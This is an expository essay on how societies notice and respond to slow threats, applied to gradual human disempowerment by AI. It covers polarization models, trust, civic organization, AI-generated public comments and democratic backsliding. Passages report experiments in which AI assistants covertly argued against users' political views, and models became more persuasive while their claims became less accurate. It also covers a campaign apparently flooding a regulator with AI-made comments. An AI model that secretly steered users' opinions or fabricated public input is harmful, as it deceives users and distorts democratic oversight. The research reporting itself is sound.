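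The study's Twitter users aren't typical of the population, and a person who stops posting about heat may still worry about climate change. Storms and wildfires may also be harder to get used to than heat. A long record can protect people from a shifting baseline by letting them compare the present with a fixed point in the past. Moore and colleagues could do this because they had temperature records from the 1980s. The measures of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues propose would be most useful if someone started collecting them before people had lost much influence.

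### Making a gradual change visible

Researchers at Princeton tested whether a different kind of chart could help. One of them had noticed that residents missed skating on the local lake, which hadn't frozen for several years. In experiments published in 2025, and described in the researchers' own account, *Informing the Boiling Frog*, they showed more than 700 people the history of a fictional town's winters. Some saw a chart of winter temperatures, and others saw a chart of whether the lake had frozen each year, with an equally strong trend. People who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more. They even thought the temperature had changed more, although their chart didn't show temperatures. The researchers found the same pattern with data from real lakes.

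In another experiment, with about 400 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to perceive a sudden shift that wasn't in the data, and they agreed more about when it had happened. More than 2,000 people took part in the whole series, according to Dubey in *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*.

These experiments tested what people perceived after looking at a chart, not whether they later acted on it. Critics could also fairly object that the charts draw attention with an illusion, since nothing sudden happened. For human influence, a comparable yes-or-no measure might be whether an official still reads every appeal against a benefits decision. This would be easier to grasp than a percentage of delegated decisions, but it would miss an official who reads every appeal and always approves what the AI recommends.

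### The ozone layer

Governments have sometimes acted early on a slow, invisible problem. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In March 1985, governments signed a convention to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer, two months before British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by roughly a third. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then set limits on CFC production, before scientists had firmly established what caused the Antarctic loss.

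Ozone depletion was easier to deal with than most slow problems. Scientists could measure ozone directly, and British records from Antarctica went back to the 1950s. The "hole" gave people a simple picture of the loss, and skin cancer gave them a personal reason to care. A few companies made most CFCs and could develop substitutes, so consumers could keep their refrigerators. In Downs's terms, the cost of solving the problem turned out to be low enough that public interest didn't have to last long.

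The Montreal Protocol, which limits the production of ozone-depleting chemicals, didn't depend on continued public attention. It required governments to review its limits regularly in light of new science, and governments have tightened the limits several times. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

Gradual disempowerment would have few of these advantages. There is no agreed measure of human influence, many organizations use AI, and no substitute would provide the same benefits without replacing human work and judgment.

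### Attention to AI in 2025 and 2026

Political interest in AI safety has already faded once. In 2023, Britain hosted an international summit on the subject, and the British and American governments announced institutes to test advanced models. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Both institutes survived, but with new names and priorities. That year, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Baumgartner and Jones, and Peters and Hogwood, give reason to expect this pattern.

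By the autumn of 2026, the American public was highly concerned about AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought development was too fast and only 8% thought it was too slow.

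Most of these questions measure what people think about AI once someone raises the subject. AI ranks lower when people weigh it against other issues. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities before the November 2026 midterm elections. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritize AI, but still placed it behind inflation and the economy. Attention was therefore rising from a modest level, and it is too early to know whether it will follow Downs's cycle.

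Lawmakers have meanwhile created rules that could outlast the current public interest in AI. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That September, California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York followed in December with a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027 and creates a state office to oversee developers. Members of Congress have proposed federal rules for the most advanced AI, but Congress had not passed any by early December 2026.

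These laws deal mainly with sudden harm. California's defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If companies and agencies slowly handed most of their decisions to AI, the change might never cause an incident that large. The new institutions could therefore work as intended without warning of a gradual loss of influence.

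People do pay attention to some gradual effects of AI, especially those they can see. The share of US workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27% (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, including 48% who strongly oppose one (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Data centers also became prominent in major midterm races. Neighbors can see a data center and a local council can often refuse one, which isn't true of a slow shift in who makes decisions.

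The press has begun to cover the broader idea of gradual disempowerment too. In October 2026, CBS News introduced it to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. The headline suggests that the editors expected few readers to know the term, but it doesn't measure how many did.

Concern about jobs could lead people to notice a wider loss of influence, because wages are one of their main sources of it. But if politicians respond as they do to disasters, they will favor direct payments to people who have already lost work, which wouldn't restore the influence those people had through their jobs.

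## Trust, polarization and agreement on a response

Once a problem has the public's attention, people still have to agree on a response and go along with it. Trust makes both easier. Polarization, the division of a public into opposed camps, makes both harder. Each comes in two forms, which matter for different kinds of response:

| Condition | Meaning | Responses that depend on it most |
|---|---|---|
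| Institutional trust | People expect bodies such as governments, courts and health agencies to act competently and fairly | Measures that people accept on official advice, such as a new vaccine |
| Trust between people | People expect most others to behave decently | Measures that work only if others do their part, such as staying home when ill |
| Opinion polarization | The camps hold opposed views on issues | Laws that need votes from both sides |
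| Dislike between parties, or affective polarization | The camps feel hostile toward each other, whatever their views | Compromises in which each side has to rely on the other |

People can dislike their opponents without disagreeing with them much. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* that Democrats thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, when the average Republican moderately supported them. Majorities of both parties also want more regulation of AI, so dislike may hinder agreement on a response to AI more than differences of opinion do.

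### Why a shared threat may not unite people

A common danger may bring a divided public together. In *Public Trust in Government*, a Pew Research Center compilation of polls since 1958, Bell (2025) reports that in January 2001, 31% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. Six weeks after the September 11 attacks, 55% did. With a Republican president in office, trust had risen by 21 points among Democrats and 32 among Republicans.

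The COVID-19 pandemic had a much smaller effect. Trust rose from 17% in March 2019 to 27% in April 2020, with a 15-point increase among Republicans but only 4 points among Democrats. By August 2020, it had fallen to 20%. The two threats differed in many ways, so comparing them can't show that polarization caused the difference in trust.

Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Polarization and tipping points*, used a computer model to explore how it could. The model has 100 agents, or simulated people, in two parties of 50. Each agent has a position on ten issues, from −1 (extreme opposition) to +1 (extreme support). These positions start out random and unrelated to party. At each step, one randomly chosen agent compares itself with another and measures the distance between them:

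D = β × (party distance) + (1 − β) × (issue distance).

Party distance is 0 within a party and 1 between parties. Issue distance runs from 0 (full agreement) to 1 (opposite extremes on everything), and β is the strength of party identity. The agent then moves closer to the other's positions with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(10(D − (1 − α)))),

and otherwise moves away from them. Here α is intolerance, so agents usually move closer when D is below 1 − α and apart when it is above.

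Suppose α is 0.5 and two agents have an issue distance of 0.3. If party identity is weak, with β at 0.1, they move closer 91% of the time if they share a party and 79% if they don't. If β is 0.5, the figures are 97% and 18%. Strong party identity therefore makes agents from different parties much more likely to move apart over the same disagreement. Moving apart increases their disagreement, which makes them more likely to move apart again.

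Macy and colleagues ran the model at different strengths of party identity. Above a critical strength, the parties suddenly split across the issues. Because of hysteresis, or dependence on past conditions, reducing party identity to just below that strength didn't reunite them. It had to fall much further when intolerance was 0.1, and when intolerance was 0.3, the parties stayed split even with party identity at zero.

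The formula shows why this happens. When β is zero, only the issues count. Members of different parties typically start about 0.18 apart, and with intolerance at 0.3 they move closer more than 99% of the time. Once the parties have split, two members of opposite parties might be 0.9 apart, and under the same settings they move closer only 12% of the time, because their disagreement on the issues is enough to keep them apart even without party loyalty.

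In the model, a shared threat is an extra issue on which everyone initially agrees. This agreement brings opponents closer together, and if it brings them close enough, they start to converge on the other issues too. Otherwise they keep moving apart and come to disagree about the threat as well. A threat that mattered enough to the agents nearly always reunited the parties, while a weak one almost never did. Between these extremes, the result depended on how divided the parties already were. For example, a threat with a weight of 0.45 failed to reunite them about half the time if extremism had reached 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with identical settings, the parties could reunite in one run and move further apart in another.

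### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that people move away from opponents' views. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt it. In an experiment, participants discussed an issue with an AI chatbot posing as a supporter of one of the parties. Those who talked to an opponent who disagreed with them became no more extreme than those who talked to an ally who agreed. But the conversations were short and the chatbot was polite, unlike many real political arguments.

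The model also has no voters, party leaders or lobbyists, and any agent can meet any other, so it resembles a small legislature more than a country. Macy and colleagues do not claim that it can predict real events, and they warn that tipping points may not exist among voters or in dislike between parties. They cite mask wearing, which became a sign of party loyalty in the United States, as an indication that the mechanism is real, but a single example chosen afterward is weak support.

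Other models make hysteresis more plausible. Lu, Gao and Szymanski's *The evolution of polarization in the legislative branch of government* (2019), which Macy and colleagues built on, fits the voting records of 30 US Congresses with a model that also has a tipping point. Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues' *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* (2021) finds hysteresis in a model of dislike between groups. In *Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline*, a divided population also can't easily reunite through gradual change, because nobody gains by being the first to cooperate. The paper argues that a war or similar crisis may be needed to restore cooperation. This is compatible with Macy and colleagues' results if the crisis is severe enough, but a slow loss of influence might never be that severe.

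### Trust during the pandemic

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared infections and deaths in 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. Raw figures would have been misleading for several reasons:

- **Reporting.** A country that tests more people finds more of its infections, so it can look worse than one that tests few. The researchers estimated infections from deaths, hospital records, reported cases and antibody surveys, and corrected deaths for underreporting.
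- **Wealth.** Income can affect both how much people trust each other and how a disease spreads. The researchers adjusted infection rates for income per person, along with season, altitude and population density.
- **Age.** Older people are much more likely to die of COVID-19. Differences in age explained 47% of the variation in the share of infected people who died, so the researchers adjusted for age as well.

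After these adjustments, countries with more trust had fewer infections. Bollyky and colleagues calculated what would have happened if every country had had at least as much trust as Denmark, which had more trust than about three-quarters of countries. If the relationship is causal, that much trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9% (95% uncertainty range 5.7% to 17.8%), and that much trust between people would have reduced them by 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). Standard ratings of pandemic preparedness were not meaningfully related to infections or to the share of infected people who died.

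Trust had no clear relationship with that share either, which makes sense if trust mainly affects whether people avoid infection. Among countries wealthy enough to have had good access to vaccines, those with more trust also had higher vaccination rates.

The 40.3% figure is probably the least secure. Bollyky and colleagues tested each social factor separately, and countries with little trust between people also tended to have more inequality and corruption. Part of the apparent benefit of trust may therefore come from lower inequality and corruption. Some of the trust surveys also took place during the pandemic, which may have changed people's answers. Even with trust included, 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

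*Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* avoids the problem of timing by using answers from 2002 to 2018. It found lower COVID-19 mortality where people had trusted each other more, though inequality may again partly explain this. In *Covid-19*, Casey (2023) found that both kinds of trust were associated with fewer deaths in a group of mainly advanced countries, and found little evidence that authoritarian governments did better. These studies make it likely that trust helped, but they don't establish how much.

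Governments can sometimes rebuild trust during a crisis. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16, Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households every day and identify patients. Bollyky and colleagues say such efforts to regain public trust helped end the epidemic.

### Trust today, and when distrust is justified

Trust isn't falling everywhere. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of 33 mostly wealthy countries, 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% had little or none. In the countries that also took part in the 2021 and 2023 surveys, the share with high or moderately high trust was 43.2% in 2021, 40.8% in 2023 and 42.7% in 2025.

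Trust has fallen much further in the United States, which wasn't in the survey. By Bell's figures, the share of Americans who trust the federal government fell from 77% in 1964 to about a quarter by 1980, and was 17% in September 2025. It recovered to more than 40% in the mid-1980s and again around 2000, but neither recovery lasted. Most of the decline therefore happened decades before modern AI.

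Losing influence could reduce trust further. According to the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), trust in government was 47 points higher among people who felt the political system gave them a say than among those who didn't. Only 31% believed that people like them had a say in government decisions. If people stopped trusting their government because they had lost influence over it, they might resist its attempts to restore that influence. But the survey can't show whether trust or feeling heard comes first, and supporters of a governing party may both trust the government more and feel better heard.

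Distrust can also be justified and lead to correction. Americans' trust in their government fell during the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, when officials misled the public. Congress responded to Watergate with new laws on campaign finance and government ethics. The OECD considers changes in trust a normal part of democracy because they give institutions a reason to improve. Where officials are corrupt, persuading people to trust them more would only help the corruption continue.

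This objection is right that more trust isn't always better. A society can best correct itself when trust depends on how institutions behave, but in the United States it depends heavily on who is president. Between May 2024 and September 2025, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, trust in government fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats and rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans. Some of this shift is reasonable, since people have grounds to trust a government that shares their goals. But a president whose supporters keep trusting the government has less to lose from misconduct, especially if they also tolerate attacks on courts and elections.

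### Can AI change what people believe?

AI could make agreement harder by manipulating opinion or easier by helping opponents understand each other. Experiments have found large immediate effects on people who talk to a chatbot about politics, but much smaller effects in ordinary use or after some time.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them on a political issue. Four of the most advanced models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. For one model, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. Special training made a small open model as persuasive as a much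 larger commercial one, so persuasive AI isn't limited to the biggest companies.

People were paid to have these conversations and might not have them in everyday life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose AI assistant. For some, it secretly argued against their view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had shifted opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no vote, these shifts would be roughly 1 and 21 percentage points.

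Four in ten people in the secret-persuasion group never encountered the argument, and those who did changed their views only slightly. They also rated the assistant as a little more biased and were less willing to keep using it. This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quickly and secretly change its users' politics with a simple instruction, but weaker evidence about the slow cultural influence that *Memetic Capture* describes, which could take years and affect many subjects at once.

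AI can also get people to act. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Both citizens trying to recover lost influence and companies opposing them could use such tools.

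### Can AI reduce division?

Chatbots can reduce dislike between supporters of opposing parties, but usually not for long. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot sometimes posed as a political opponent who agreed with the participant or an ally who disagreed. Lira Luttges and colleagues had Democrats talk for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical Republican.

| Experiment | Chatbot's role | Immediate effect | Later effect |
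|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Opponent who agreed | Dislike 5.3 points lower than after talking to an agreeing ally | None detected after a month |
| Kim and colleagues | Ally who disagreed | Dislike 3.1 points lower than after talking to an agreeing ally | None detected after a month |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Typical Republican | Warmth toward Republicans 0.46 standard deviations higher than after a chat about pets | 0.05 after a week, not statistically significant |

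The disagreeing ally reduced the gap mainly by making people feel colder toward their own party, which may not help people cooperate. The comparison with an agreeing ally also does not show whether like-minded chatbots increase dislike. If they do, part of the apparent benefit comes from avoiding that increase.

A temporary improvement could still matter if it led to contact between real people. In another of Lira Luttges and colleagues' experiments, 67% of those who had talked with a chatbot from the other party chose to talk with a real opponent rather than spend three minutes thinking about their own death, compared with 61% of the others. The chatbots expressed more extreme views than the average member of the party they represented, so AI could also mislead people about their opponents. Even so, participants' beliefs about the other side became more accurate on average, because many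 had started with worse misconceptions.

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to try a more direct way of reaching agreement. Group members write down their opinions, and an AI model drafts statements that the group might endorse. A second model predicts how much each member will like each draft. Members then criticize the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

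*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part in the tests. Just over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were also less divided afterward and that the statements gave minority views weight in proportion to their support.

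One critic, Volpe, objects that a system designed to maximize agreement may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason freely with one another. The system may also have trouble attracting the people who most need it. In a separate study, people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI, especially those already skeptical of AI.

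## Associations and organized collective action

People can agree on a response and still leave the work to one another. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose each of a river town's 10,000 residents would gain $50 from cleaner water, and a lawsuit against the factory upstream would cost $100,000, or $10 per resident. If everyone paid, the town would gain five times what it spent. But if each $10 raises the chance of winning by one in 10,000, a resident who pays gets back half a cent on average. Each resident therefore does better by keeping the money and hoping others pay. This is the collective action problem, and people who benefit without contributing are called free riders. The factory doesn't have this problem, because it pays for its own defense and keeps everything it gains by winning.

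Olson argued that groups can fail to act together even when everyone agrees on the goal and how to reach it. Small groups sometimes act, though usually less than would be best for them. Large groups need either compulsion, such as mandatory union membership, or a separate benefit that only contributors receive. Olson concluded that large groups get their political power as a by-product of compelling membership or providing such benefits.

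Olson's theory is better at explaining why a shared interest isn't enough to make people act than why they do act. Many people join protests at great personal risk, although one more protester hardly affects the result. Olson thought such altruism rarely mattered where economic interests were at stake, and he considered the theory less useful for religious and charitable groups. Still, gradual disempowerment would make collective action hard to organize, because nearly everyone would share the benefit of keeping human influence, while a few companies could gain a great deal from replacing it.

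### Mobilizing and organizing

A standing organization solves part of the collective action problem in advance. Members who pay monthly dues have already raised the money for a lawsuit. Elected leaders can file it without first settling who speaks for the town, and members who have run meetings or negotiated before already know how. People who attend out of habit don't work out each time whether their presence will matter.

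The political scientist Hahrie Han studied why some local chapters of civic associations get much more out of their volunteers than others. According to Commons Library's *How Organizations Develop Activists*, a summary of Han's 2014 book, the most active chapters both mobilized and organized. Mobilizing means getting people who already care about an issue to act, such as by signing a petition. Organizing builds their motivation and skills so that they keep acting and can lead others. In Scholars Strategy Network's *Organizing for Leadership* (2021), Han gives the example of someone who offers to stuff envelopes for an hour a week. An organizer accepts the offer, then finds tasks that make the volunteer want to do more.

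The most active chapters also had volunteers work together and let them choose their own methods. Volunteers then came back partly for each other's company, which is the kind of separate benefit Olson described. But Han compared existing chapters, so keen volunteers may also have made organizing easier.

Rebuilding a group is slow because organizers train people individually. If each experienced organizer can train one more each year, a group with 100 organizers will have 800 in three years, but a group that has shrunk to ten will need more than six years to reach 800. Communities can still build new organizations. In the Australian district of Indi, a campaign held about 50 kitchen-table discussions with almost 500 residents, and in 2013 its independent candidate unseated the sitting member of parliament. The campaign recruited mostly through existing friendships, and not every community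 has many of these.

### Declining membership

Putnam (1995), in *Bowling Alone*, argued that Americans were withdrawing from associations of nearly every kind. The title refers to a 40% fall in league bowling between 1980 and 1993, while the number of bowlers rose by 10%. The table's union figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) and the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*, and the other figures come from Putnam.

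| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who had attended a public meeting on town or school affairs in the past year | 22% (1973) | 13% (1993) |
| American adults who volunteered regularly | 24% (1974) | 20% (1989) |
| Average number of group memberships, college-educated Americans | 2.8 (1967) | 2.0 (1993) |
| Average number of group memberships, American high school graduates | 1.8 (1967) | 1.2 (1993) |
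| Members of parent-teacher associations (PTAs) | Over 12 million (1964) | About 7 million (mid-1990s) |
| US employees in unions | 20.1% (1983) | 10.0% (2025) |
| Employees in unions, OECD average | 30% (1985) | 15% (2023/24) |

Critics replied that participation had changed form. The political scientist Everett Ladd pointed out that many parents had moved to school groups outside the national PTA. Putnam conceded that 40% of Americans said they belonged to a small support group, but doubted that such groups create strong obligations. The decline in memberships is clear only in comparisons of people with the same level of education. The overall average was stagnant or fell only slightly, because Americans were becoming more educated and educated people join more groups. The overall average may matter more for a society's total capacity to act. Voting, which Putnam also found in decline,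 has since recovered. About two-thirds of eligible Americans voted in 2020, the highest share in more than a century.

The sociologist Theda Skocpol focused more on the kinds of groups people join than on how many they join. In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), she argued that large federations, such as veterans' groups and women's clubs, had given way to advocacy groups run by professionals. The federations linked local chapters to state and national bodies, and ordinary members could rise through them to become leaders. One of them, the American Legion, helped draft and pass the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for veterans' education. The newer groups employ experts and raise money by mail and from foundations, so they rely more on members' money than on their time.

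Putnam described the same change. AARP, which represents older Americans, grew from 400,000 members in 1960 to 33 million in 1993, but most members of such groups never attend a meeting. AARP can still be very effective in Washington, but its members don't get practice in acting together or the trust that Putnam expected regular meetings to build.

Unions have the longest consistent record of decline. In 2025, 5.9% of US private-sector employees belonged to one, compared with 32.9% in the public sector. The OECD reports that membership has fallen in most wealthy countries, but nearly half or more of employees belong to unions in Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Sweden, Belgium and Norway. In all of these except Norway, union-linked bodies help run unemployment insurance, which gives workers a separate reason to join, as Olson would have predicted. Employers have stayed organized. About 55% of private-sector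 employees work for a firm that belongs to an employers' association, down from 59% in the 1980s.

These declines began decades before modern AI and have other causes, including new labor laws in Britain and New Zealand and the end of central planning in Eastern Europe. AI could add to the declines. A worker who loses a job to AI stops paying union dues and meeting colleagues, and those who remain have less power to disrupt the business by striking. Hong Kong hospital workers had that power in February 2020 because hospitals couldn't run without them. When they went on strike, the government closed all but three of its border checkpoints with mainland China.

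### Why fewer nonviolent campaigns succeed

If weaker organization makes collective action less effective, mass movements may succeed less often. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) examined campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that sought to remove a national government or win independence. Chenoweth counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. Of the campaigns that had ended, 51% of nonviolent ones and 26% of violent ones succeeded. But the nonviolent success rate fell from 65% in the 1990s to less than 34% after 2010, and average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population to 1.3%.

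There are several competing explanations:

- **Governments learned.** They infiltrate movements, divide them and provoke them into violence. According to Peace Science Digest, 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met with some lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006, although mass killings became rarer.
- **Foreign pressure weakened.** The United States did less to promote democracy abroad, so governments had less to lose from repression.
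- **Movements changed.** They came to rely on demonstrations organized online instead of strikes and long preparation, and more than half had a violent fringe, up from about a third.
- **More groups tried.** In Waging Nonviolence (2017), Chenoweth suggests that many of the groups newly adopting these methods lacked the skills to use them well.

Chenoweth favors changes within movements as the explanation, because regimes that looked unshakable have often fallen to well-prepared campaigns. But the explanations are hard to separate, since better repression could keep people at home and government agents can help create a violent fringe. The number of new nonviolent campaigns also rose from 60 in the 2000s to 96 in the 2010s. If about half succeeded in the first decade and a third in the second, successes went from about 30 to 32, so their number may not have fallen. These campaigns also aimed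 to bring down governments or win independence, so they are only indirect evidence about how democracies ordinarily correct course.

In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci explained why a large protest is now weaker evidence of what a movement can do next than one of the same size used to be. The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging buses, food and speakers, so a government that saw the crowd could infer that the people behind it were capable of much more. Organizers can now use social media to fill a square in days, before the movement's members have learned to make decisions together or change tactics.

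Movements that form quickly still sometimes succeed. In September 2025, young Nepalis who had organized largely online forced their prime minister to resign within days, though some of the protests were violent.

### AI-written comments

AI may make written comments weaker evidence of public concern, as social media did with the size of crowds. Officials have long treated a large volume of letters as a sign that people care, because writing one takes effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that this effort also kept the number of submissions within what staff could read. If AI removes that effort, an agency could not infer much from how many comments it receives or how polished they are, even if it confirmed that every comment came from a real person.

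In June 2025, the air quality agency for the Los Angeles region voted on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency expected the fees to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that more than 20,000 opposing comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. An agenda item normally draws fewer than six comments. Reading all 20,000 at three minutes each would take one person about 25 working weeks. The agency's board rejected the fees by seven votes to five.

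Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* adds that the agency tried to check about 175 of the senders. Five replied, and three said they hadn't sent a comment. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of false comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick denies sending messages without consent or using AI to fabricate them, and the agency never established that AI wrote the comments.

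The headline's claim that the comments swayed the decision is also uncertain. Agency insiders thought the comments almost certainly influenced it. But almost 40 local governments opposed the fees, many residents objected to the cost, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. With a margin of two votes, any of these pressures, including the comments, could have been decisive.

*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports another such case, in which a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters about a similar rule to the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency. The agency's staff then recommended a year's delay. A business group had paid the software company, and Chevron gave that group about $150,000 in the same period. The group wouldn't say what Chevron's money was for.

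Agencies can defend themselves, but every method has drawbacks. Software that filters out AI text will reject some real people or let many fakes through. Identity checks may discourage people who worry about privacy, and complicated forms favor organizations with paid staff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest replacing some open comment periods with panels of randomly selected citizens, which are much harder to flood because nobody can volunteer for them.

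### A campaign for rules on AI comments

In California Environmental Voters' *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General*, environmental and health groups responded to the Los Angeles comments by asking state and local prosecutors to investigate. State lawmakers repeated the request to the attorney general in March 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). By then, State Senator Christopher Cabaldon had introduced SB 1159, a bill to stop AI systems from counting as members of the public.

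Many local governments supported California's SB 1159, according to an Assembly committee analysis. Two civil liberties groups opposed it, arguing that it would make participation harder without doing much about fraud. Lawmakers then amended it to protect people who use AI to take part themselves. The bill passed 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB1159*, 2026).

The governor signed SB 1159 on September 30, 2026. The law bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a person contacted a government agency, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). People may still use AI for their own comments if they send no more than a person ordinarily would. The section that bans impersonation sets no penalty, and the law doesn't clearly prevent a company from drafting thousands of letters for people who agree to sign them.

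The correction took 15 months from the vote to the law, and the law didn't restore the rejected fees. The correction also relied on capacities that are declining elsewhere. The public learned about the comments from newspaper reporters who had requested the agency's records. The advocacy groups already had staff and contacts in the legislature, so they could act within weeks. Local governments also had their own reasons to want the law, so the groups don't deserve all the credit for it.

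### AI as an organizing tool

AI can also help people who want to act together. A neighborhood group without a lawyer could have it explain a 400-page proposal, translate leaflets or keep track of volunteers. This reduces Olson's problem by making it easier to contribute. In the river town, paying $10 for an average return of half a cent made no sense, but clicking once to send a letter might. However, officials can learn little about how much the sender cares from a letter that took one click, and the factory can produce letters just as easily.

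Most of these uses of AI help with mobilizing. Conversations with AI persuaded more people to sign a petition in experiments that did not measure whether anyone stayed active. AI could also help with organizing if groups used the time it saved to coach volunteers. But if they gave it all the simple chores, they would have less to offer someone with only an hour a week to spare. Many people who later led organizations first got involved through chores like stuffing envelopes.

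## Democratic backsliding and the removal of political checks

A campaign that wins public support still needs a court, a legislature or an election to force a change. In democratic backsliding, those in office weaken elections, courts, media and other checks step by step. It is the best-documented case of a process that removes the means of correcting it. The cases below have causes other than AI.

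Elected leaders can remove the checks on their power one at a time, a form of backsliding that Bermeo (2016) calls executive aggrandizement in *On Democratic Backsliding*. The steps include taking control of the bureaucracy and jailing opponents, according to *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown* (Cleary and Öztürk, 2022). This gradual process differs from a coup, in which soldiers or officials seize power suddenly. Elected leaders can also stage coups, as Peru's president Alberto Fujimori did in 1992 when he closed Congress with the army's support. Bermeo found that open coups and blatant election-day fraud have declined since the Cold War, while executive aggrandizement has become more common.

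Executive aggrandizement is harder for opponents to rally against than a coup, because it happens through a series of laws and appointments, which an elected parliament may have approved, rather than through an obvious crime on a single date.

### How each step makes the next harder to stop

Governments that remove political checks often begin with the courts, because judges could strike down later measures. In El Salvador, a Congress controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party replaced the Supreme Court's judges. Bukele then won a second term in 2024 despite a constitutional ban on immediate re-election, and in 2025 Congress abolished presidential term limits. This account comes from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual report of V-Dem, a Sweden-based project that measures democracy worldwide.

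Once the courts are friendly to a government, it can change the electoral rules. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution without votes from other parties. It also rewrote the electoral law, and in 2014 it kept its two-thirds majority with about 45% of the vote.

Control of the media then makes it harder for voters to learn what the government has done. Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) won power in 2015. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) describes a law of January 2016 that let a minister hire and fire the heads of public television and radio. Dozens of journalists, editors and managers soon lost their jobs or resigned under pressure. Research on local newspapers suggests that officials also behave worse when fewer reporters are watching them.

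A government with a loyal civil service can use the state against its remaining critics. Indian tax and police agencies have raided organizations that survived new limits on foreign funding, and thousands of others lost their licenses. Slovakia's government closed its special prosecutor's office in 2024.

Invented numbers can illustrate how these losses add up. Suppose courts, voters, reporters and civil servants each have an independent 40% chance of stopping an abuse. An abuse then gets past all four 13% of the time. If the government has captured the courts, that rises to 22%. It reaches 36% with two checks gone and 60% with three. Real checks also depend on one another, since courts protect reporters and reporters tell voters what the courts have found, so losing one usually weakens the rest.

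The order varies between countries, and the leader isn't always the one who gains. In Peru, Congress accumulated power at the expense of a series of weak presidents.

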